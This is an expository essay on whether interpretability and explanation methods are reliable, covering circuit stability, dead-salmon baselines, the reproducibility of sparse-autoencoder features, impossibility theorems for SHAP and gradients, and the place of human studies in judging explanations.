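*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general form for the target. A researcher chooses a distribution of questions q about the network, a class of permitted explanations and a measure of error D. The best explanation e then minimises

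L(e) = E[ D(the network's answer to q, the answer e predicts) ]

If several explanations tie for the minimum, a stricter test may distinguish between them. For example, when Chen and colleagues searched for circuits that only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their combined connections. That figure rose to 34% when the circuits had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word.

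### Tests against untrained networks

The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis, without correcting for the thousands of locations tested, found brain activity that seemed to respond to the photographs. In the paper's language-model version, a simple classifier trained on the activity of a network with random weights could partly predict whether film reviews were positive. The network had learned nothing about sentiment, but information about the words survives random processing.

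This suggests a significance test. The researcher repeats the whole analysis on B networks with random weights and counts how many, say r, score at least as well as the trained network. The p-value is (r + 1)/(B + 1), so 20 random networks are enough to get below 0.05 if none of them scores as well. Randomising a single layer or shuffling the labels tests narrower alternatives. A low p-value shows that the result depends on training, but a wrong explanation of a trained network could also produce one.

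*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) uses untrained models to check a method that reads features directly from a model's internal dimensions. None of 175 candidate features reached the threshold in untrained versions of two models, but 11 did in a third. This is encouraging, but the check used only one random network per model, so it does not show how much the counts vary from one random network to another.

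### Resampled prompts and changed settings

With a fixed rule for altering prompts, the average effect of a connection is an ordinary mean, so the law of large numbers applies. Méloux and colleagues computed the exact effects in GPT-2 for individual prompts and found a standard deviation of about half the mean. For gradient-based estimates, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce these figures to about 5% and 10% of the mean. Even small errors can change which connections the program keeps, because they can move a connection across the cut-off.

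They resampled the prompts 100 times and reran EAP-IG on each sample. Across three models and three tasks, the average Jaccard index between two circuits was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this index share about 72% of their connections. Rewording the prompts instead gave an index of 0.80, or about 89% shared. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its index under resampling is at least 0.8, and the average circuit in their study falls below that.

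Changing the program's settings had larger effects, but these are weaker evidence than their size suggests. In one comparison on the task with names, the index fell to 0.07 because the two circuits, with nine and six connections, shared only one. But each circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, and two inaccurate circuits can easily differ even if accurate ones would agree.

Using more prompts will reduce sampling error but will not help choose between equally good circuits. Méloux and colleagues distinguish these problems and note that they cannot tell from their measurements how much of the instability comes from each.

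Some methods now have guarantees. *Certified Circuits* (2026) runs the search on many random subsets of the data to find a circuit that provably survives limited edits to the dataset. The method works on GPT-2 and, with 1,000 subsets, takes about 2.4 times as long as an ordinary search. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that a circuit stays close to the model over a continuous range of inputs, which is nearer to a guarantee of correctness. But the proof depends on software for verifying neural networks, and exact verification is still feasible only for small models.

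### Features that come back

A simple test of whether sparse autoencoders converge is to train the same one twice from different random starting weights. Paulo and Belrose did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), using the same data in the same order. They paired the features of the two runs and counted a pair as shared if the cosine of the angle between them was at least 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees or less. The runs shared only 42% of their features for a model with 160 million parameters, and 30% for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B. With nine runs on the smaller model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in no other run.

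A feature that does not recur in a second training run can still have a convincing label. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well where the feature was active. The most similar feature in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 to it and a different meaning. Someone who trained only one autoencoder would not know whether a feature would recur.

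Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and estimated each feature's probability of reappearing. The average was about 0.75, which is not directly comparable with the 42% because the model was different and the matching rule was looser. Most features reappeared in either nearly every run or almost none. The unstable ones were active less often. Removing four times as many of them, to compensate for their rarity, still damaged the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones.

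Unstable features may also describe something stable. Suppose one run learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another learns

(2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

The largest cosine between the runs is 2/3, so no feature counts as shared, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy similar spaces. These spaces are large, with an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole, so some overlap would occur by chance. Still, the space may be a better target than the individual features, just as a group of dependent inputs can have a stable Shapley value even when the values of its members are unstable.

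More training data makes features more stable in some settings but not others. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64% of features were stable after a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) when the autoencoder could use 64 features at a time, and 56% when it could use 128. With 256, almost none were stable at any amount of data tested. Statistics from a single run could partly predict which features would recur in other runs. Given one stable and one unstable feature, these statistics ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time, while ranking by how often each feature is active did so 61% of the time. This could spare researchers some repeated training.

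Theory partly explains when individual features can be recovered. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that a network with enough capacity can represent the underlying variables of its data up to an arbitrary linear mixing, like the rotation above. Sparse coding can undo the mixing if few variables are active at once and the way the data combine them meets a further condition. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives conditions under which two trained autoencoders must have nearly the same features. The low recurrence rates suggest that many autoencoders in use do not meet such conditions.

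The model may not use a feature even if it recurs in every run, because all the runs could share a bias. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites work in which autoencoders found interpretable features in language models with random weights.

### What an intervention can test

A defender of these methods could reply that nobody needs to define the true explanation in advance. If someone claims that an attention head carries a person's name, a researcher can replace the head's activity with its activity on a prompt about someone else. If the model's answer does not change to match, that is evidence against the claim. The effect of one replacement on one prompt can be computed exactly, so it exists and has no sampling error, and few methods in the earlier sections offer anything as solid.

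This reply works well for specific claims about effects, but less well for claims that a circuit is the mechanism behind a behaviour. All 159 matches in the XOR network passed every interchange intervention, even though they described incompatible computations. An intervention can also miss a component that matters, because another component may compensate. In GPT-2, removing one of the three key connections barely affected the answers.

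A positive result also needs a comparison, because changing a network's activity in almost any direction may affect its output. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how models explain their own answers, repeats its interventions with two kinds of null direction. One is random but matches the typical statistics of the model's activity. The other, which proved the stricter test, comes from the same fitting procedure run on shuffled labels. If the null direction works as well as the real one, the effect comes from the procedure rather than from the intended concept.

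Méloux and colleagues suggest that people with practical aims may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have lets them predict or control the model. To change an answer, they can use any circuit through which an intervention reliably changes it. But to remove a behaviour, they have to know about the alternative circuits, because disabling h₁ in the network with two copies leaves the output unchanged.

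## What a guaranteed explanation can still fail to tell

Suppose a program returns the exact SHAP values for the refused loan applicant. The values exist, the algorithm is correct and no sampling error remains. The applicant may still learn nothing about how the lender's model scores other people, or how it would score the applicant after a pay rise. Günther and colleagues (August 2025, revised 30 November 2026) prove this for several popular methods. They assume that every explanation is exact, so neither more computation nor more data would help.

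### What an explanation rules out

The applicant knows the prediction and perhaps something about the kind of model the lender uses. Let F be the class of all functions that the applicant considers possible, f the real model and x₀ the applicant's own data. Günther and colleagues compare two sets:

F_predict = all g in F with g(x₀) = f(x₀)

F_explain = all g in F_predict with the same explanation as f at x₀

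Learning the explanation narrows the possibilities from the first set to the second, but not always usefully. A decision tree is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is 0 for almost every applicant. Someone who learns that the gradient is 0 can rule out only trees that split at exactly the applicant's own income or debt.

The definition therefore concerns the model's predictions for other people. An explanation is informative if, for n other applicants drawn at random, there is a positive probability that it rules out some list of predictions for them that was possible before. An explanation that merely repeats the prediction it is meant to explain is perfectly accurate but uninformative.

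For example, suppose the applicant knows that the lender's formula is linear. The prediction of 5 and the gradient (2, −1) then determine the whole formula, and with it everyone's score. Now suppose the applicant knows only that the model stays within 0.002 of some linear function. It could be

2 × income − debt − 0.001 × sin(5000 × (income − 3))

This function also gives the applicant a score of 5, and it never differs from the lender's formula by more than 0.001. But its gradient at the applicant's data is (−3, −1), which suggests that a higher income lowers the score. Ripples this small can give the gradient any value, so the gradient no longer limits what the predictions for other applicants can be.

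The theorems for richer classes follow the same pattern. They assume that features vary continuously, that every combination of feature values is possible, and that SHAP is computed in its marginal version.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, even with a limit on its slopes, or any polynomial | Limits on the slopes and on how fast they change |
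| SHAP | A tree of any depth, or a sum of one-feature trees of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with precision below 1 | A tree of any depth | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Anchor with precision 1 | – | Nothing more |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A tree of any depth, or any continuous function | A limit on the tree's depth |
| Counterfactual, guaranteed nearest | – | Nothing more |

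A perfect anchor and a guaranteed nearest counterfactual are both informative because each defines a region in which everyone gets the same decision as the applicant. But counterfactual software usually uses heuristics and returns a point that is close, though not provably the closest, which establishes the decision only at that point.

### Why deep trees escape SHAP

Apart from the applicant's own prediction and the population average, SHAP values depend only on recombined inputs, and each of these has either the applicant's exact income or the applicant's exact debt. If both vary continuously, another applicant drawn at random will almost certainly share neither. The proof uses this gap to build a second tree:

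1. Start from the real tree and choose any predictions for n other applicants.
2. Put a tiny box around each of them, small enough to miss the first applicant's exact income and debt, and return the chosen prediction inside the box.
3. Correct the average output by changing the tree in some other region that also misses that income and debt.

Suppose we raise the score by 1 in the boxes, which contain 0.1% of the population. The average rises by 0.001, and we can restore it by lowering the score by 0.01 in a region with 10% of the population. The second tree then has the same SHAP values as the first but makes whatever predictions we chose in the boxes. The construction fails only if the real tree gives everyone the highest or lowest score allowed, because then we can't adjust other scores to restore the average.

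Explanations for a million applicants would not help either, since the boxes can be placed to miss all of their incomes and debts. Günther and colleagues prove that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, except that several overlapping imperfect anchors may combine into a perfect one.

A limit on depth blocks the construction. A tree of depth K has at most 2^K leaves, so if a list of predictions uses all of them, none remain to correct the average. This makes some lists impossible, but perhaps only very elaborate ones. At depth 10, the lists in the proof need all 1,024 leaves. A positive result in the table is therefore much weaker than it sounds, and Günther and colleagues present informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

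### Certainty and background knowledge

Under this definition, only what an explanation rules out with certainty counts, which is a severe test. Suppose an anchor has a precision of 0.99, so the next applicant covered by the rule has a 99% chance of getting the same decision. The anchor still counts as uninformative for deep trees, because any finite group of applicants could consist of exceptions. By this standard, even a list of the model's predictions for a million random applicants would be uninformative, although it is excellent evidence of how often the model refuses people. Günther and colleagues leave conclusions that hold with high probability to future work.

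SHAP does only slightly better if we also count conclusions that are merely probable. Subtracting the sum of the scores from the prediction gives the model's average prediction. If a model returns probabilities and its average is 0.01, at most 2% of applicants can have a probability of 0.5 or more. We learn something about the model from this, but nothing about income or debt.

The division of the total between income and debt is less helpful. Any deep tree with the right prediction and the right average will have the real tree's SHAP values if we replace it with the real tree in thin slices around the applicant's exact income and debt, then slightly correct the average. Together, these changes can be small enough to affect fewer than one applicant in a million. The scores for single features are therefore compatible with almost any treatment of almost everyone else, unless the recipient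 has some reason to think such slices unlikely.

There is often reason to expect that a model does not single out a later applicant. Training algorithms choose splits to fit the training data, and isolating someone who is not in that data does not improve the fit. The theorem shows that drawing conclusions about other people from SHAP values requires an assumption about the model that the values do not supply. It does not show that ordinary models isolate applicants in this way.

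A lender could supply it by publishing, alongside the explanation, a limit on how quickly the model's slopes change. Suppose they change by at most β for each £10,000 of income. Then raising the applicant's income by t × £10,000 changes the score by 2t, plus or minus at most βt²/2. If β is 0.5, a rise of £20,000 adds at least three points, which guarantees approval. If β is 1,000, the gradient guarantees an increase only for rises of less than £40. Any such limit makes the gradient informative in the formal sense, but the gradient is useful only if the limit is tight.

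The limit need not apply to the whole model. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient becomes informative if it comes with a radius within which the slopes provably change slowly. Someone still has to establish that radius, and checking a few nearby inputs would not be enough, because the slopes could change quickly between them.

### No better than guessing

Many people use explanations to answer a narrower question, such as whether a higher income would raise the model's output. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) treats this as a hypothesis test. A user sees only a feature's attribution score and must decide between two kinds of local behaviour, such as the output rising or falling as the feature increases. The test's specificity is its lowest probability of a correct answer over all models of the first kind, and its sensitivity is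 the corresponding minimum for the second kind. Ignoring the score and tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both.

The main theorem covers methods with two properties. Completeness means that the scores sum to the prediction minus the average over some baseline, and linearity means that a model made of separate one-feature pieces gets the scores of its pieces. SHAP and integrated gradients have both. If the class of possible models is rich enough, every test based on such a score satisfies

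specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so no test beats guessing. The proof shows that any local behaviour can occur together with any score, because the score also depends on what the model does far away.

Suppose a subsidised loan scheme for people on middle incomes scores applicants as 10 − |income − 5|, with income in units of £10,000, and incomes are spread evenly from £0 to £100,000. Someone who earns £60,000 scores 9 and the average score is 7.5, so the SHAP value of income is exactly +1.5, but earning more would lower the score. A SHAP value of 0 can also mislead. Under the original lender's formula, income has a SHAP value of 0 for an applicant with an average income, although another £10,000 would add two points to the score.

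The gradient gives the right direction in both cases, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it reliably detects whether a model responds to sufficiently small changes. In their no-free-lunch theorem, Han and colleagues prove only that every explanation fits badly somewhere. The newer result is more troubling because the failure occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

Like the definition of informativeness, this theorem concerns the worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the average case, for models of the form axⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. They report that at x = 1 the SHAP value and the slope have opposite signs between 25% and 50% of the time. This holds if the baseline values average 0, but not for every baseline their statement allows. For example, if n = 2 and the only baseline value is 0.84, the signs differ only about 1.5% of the time.

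The experiments are better evidence about ordinary models. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether explanation methods could tell if increasing a feature raises the output more than decreasing it, and if the output is unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. Every method was close to guessing on the three image datasets, but those tests concerned single pixels, and people rarely use a heat map to learn about a single pixel.

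SHAP's value of +1.5 is a correct comparison with the average applicant, and it misleads only someone who wanted to know the effect of a pay rise. Anyone who can run the model can test that directly. Suppose the score changes by at most five points per £10,000, and the applicant wants to know whether any rise of up to £20,000 would move it by more than 0.1. Fifty evaluations, £400 apart, are enough. If all of them return the current score, no rise in that range can move it by more than 0.1. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten pixels, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 evaluations for a test that raises no false alarms and detects over 90% of real effects.

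### What the number means

A user can misread a well-defined number by confusing a comparison with a forecast. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanation research has neglected this problem. They say that a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive concept and the relationship between the two is clear. Counterfactuals meet this condition because they show what would have to change to get another decision, and anchors meet it too. Both can still be uninformative for complex models, so a clear meaning does not guarantee that an explanation is informative about other cases.

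Nobody can strictly prove that a formula captures an informal idea, but Bordt and colleagues describe two kinds of argument that come close. One is convergence. In the 1930s, mathematicians proposed several definitions of what a procedure can compute, which all turned out to be equivalent. The other is derivation, which means listing the properties that any acceptable formula must have and showing that only one formula has them. The uniqueness theorem for Shapley values looks like such an argument, but it doesn't specify how to remove a feature.

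Bordt and colleagues see divergence among methods that score features by importance. These methods give such different answers that they cannot all formalise the same concept. Such disagreement is common in practice. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used such methods. Of these, 22 almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had seen them disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

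Nearly all the data scientists accepted that the raw numbers were not comparable, since LIME reports coefficients and SHAP reports shares of a total. They expected the methods to agree on the most important features, their order and the direction of their effects. Krishna and colleagues then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to data scientists in an online study and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide.

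This supports a weaker conclusion than the one Bordt and colleagues draw. In the subsidised loan scheme, SHAP gives income +1.5 and the gradient gives it −1. The two values differ even in sign, though both are exact. At most one of them can be "the" importance of income, but each answers a question that a person might ask. The mean and the median of a set of incomes also differ, and economists use both. The disagreement is therefore a reason to distrust the word "importance" and any method, such as Grad-CAM, whose output answers no question that anyone has identified, but it does not show that the gradient lacks an interpretation.

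*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement between explanation methods as something developers can control when they train a model. If a developer has trained a model so that two methods agree on it, their agreement is weak evidence that they measure the same thing.

A heat map can also leave unclear which property of a highlighted region the network is responding to. *Signal or noise?* examines networks that classify electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. A map might highlight the T-wave, a bump near the end of each heartbeat. The network could be responding to the bump's height, shape or timing, and a cardiologist would draw different conclusions from each. The maps also changed when the researchers retrained the network from another random start, with an average correlation of only 0.52.

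A clear definition does not prevent misreading. Bordt and colleagues point to the p-value, which researchers have long mistaken for the probability that a hypothesis is true. Similarly, some people take a score of zero for a protected attribute, such as ethnicity, as proof that a model is fair. Bordt and colleagues recommend computing an existing measure of fairness instead of inferring fairness from an explanation. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, such as the sensor that recorded only background noise. Scores from these methods can therefore mislead people about the outcome even when the program makes no error.

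### Whether known targets make human studies unnecessary

Ghidini names three problems that statistics does not solve. Explanations need a purpose, which depends on the application. They should be simple, and she concedes that an expected difference between model outputs is harder to grasp than a heat map. People also need training to define and use statistical explanations. Bordt and colleagues agree that training is needed. They expect most explanations to help mainly experts, with counterfactuals as an exception.

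The first problem is the most serious for her programme, because an explanation's purpose determines its target. A developer looking for bugs and a loan applicant should fill in the blanks in her formula differently, and neither can learn how from a convergence proof.

Even so, Ghidini claims that having a true value to compare with "completely eradicates the need for human studies". She is largely right about correctness, because comparing an estimate with its target requires no volunteers. But in the next paragraph she concedes more than she suggests when she allows that a good explanation might also have to be useful, and that measuring usefulness may involve people.

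Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) give a theoretical reason in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They value an explanation by how much it improves decisions, such as whether to order a biopsy. An ideal doctor would see all of a patient's data and the model's prediction, and would know exactly how both relate to the disease. Because a program computes the explanation from the same data and prediction, this doctor would decide equally well without it. Explanations can therefore improve decisions only because real doctors fall short of this ideal, for example by overlooking something in an X-ray. How they fall short depends on the doctors and cannot be determined from any property of the formula.

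This result concerns decisions about individual cases. Günther and colleagues instead study an auditor who wants to learn about an unknown model. This auditor may learn something about the model from an explanation that one case and its prediction do not reveal.

Guo and colleagues propose three measurements. The first is the most that an ideal decision-maker could gain from the case data, which is also the most that any explanation could help a person gain. In a biopsy example with chest X-rays, it was about 0.12, or roughly a quarter of what the ideal decision-maker would score without any information about the patient. The second is how much of this possible gain people do not already achieve on their own. The third is the causal effect of showing people the explanation, and measuring it requires an experiment with human participants.

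So far, explanations appear to have little effect on people's decisions. Guo and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 370 studies of AI-assisted decisions, about half of which included explanations. Providing an explanation did not significantly improve the decisions. The explanations may have been incorrect, correct but irrelevant to the decision, or ignored, and the average result can't distinguish between these possibilities.

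The human-centred view of explanation starts from this problem. Its advocates want designers to ask who will use an explanation and what that person needs to know. Some also expect explanations of models to resemble the reasons people give for their own behaviour, so that users can trust and work with a model as they would with a colleague. Bordt and colleagues reject this analogy and consider aims like trust too broad for any single statistic. But they agree that research should begin with questions people actually have, and finding out what those questions are requires studying people.

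Attention to users also has limits. If the exact SHAP values rule out nothing about other applicants, a better chart of them won't either, as Günther and colleagues point out. Studies should also test what participants infer from an explanation, not just whether they find it helpful. Researchers could show people the income score of +1.5 from the subsidised loan scheme and ask whether the applicant should hope for a pay rise. The correct answer is no, and the share who say yes would measure an error that a more precise estimate of the score would not remove.
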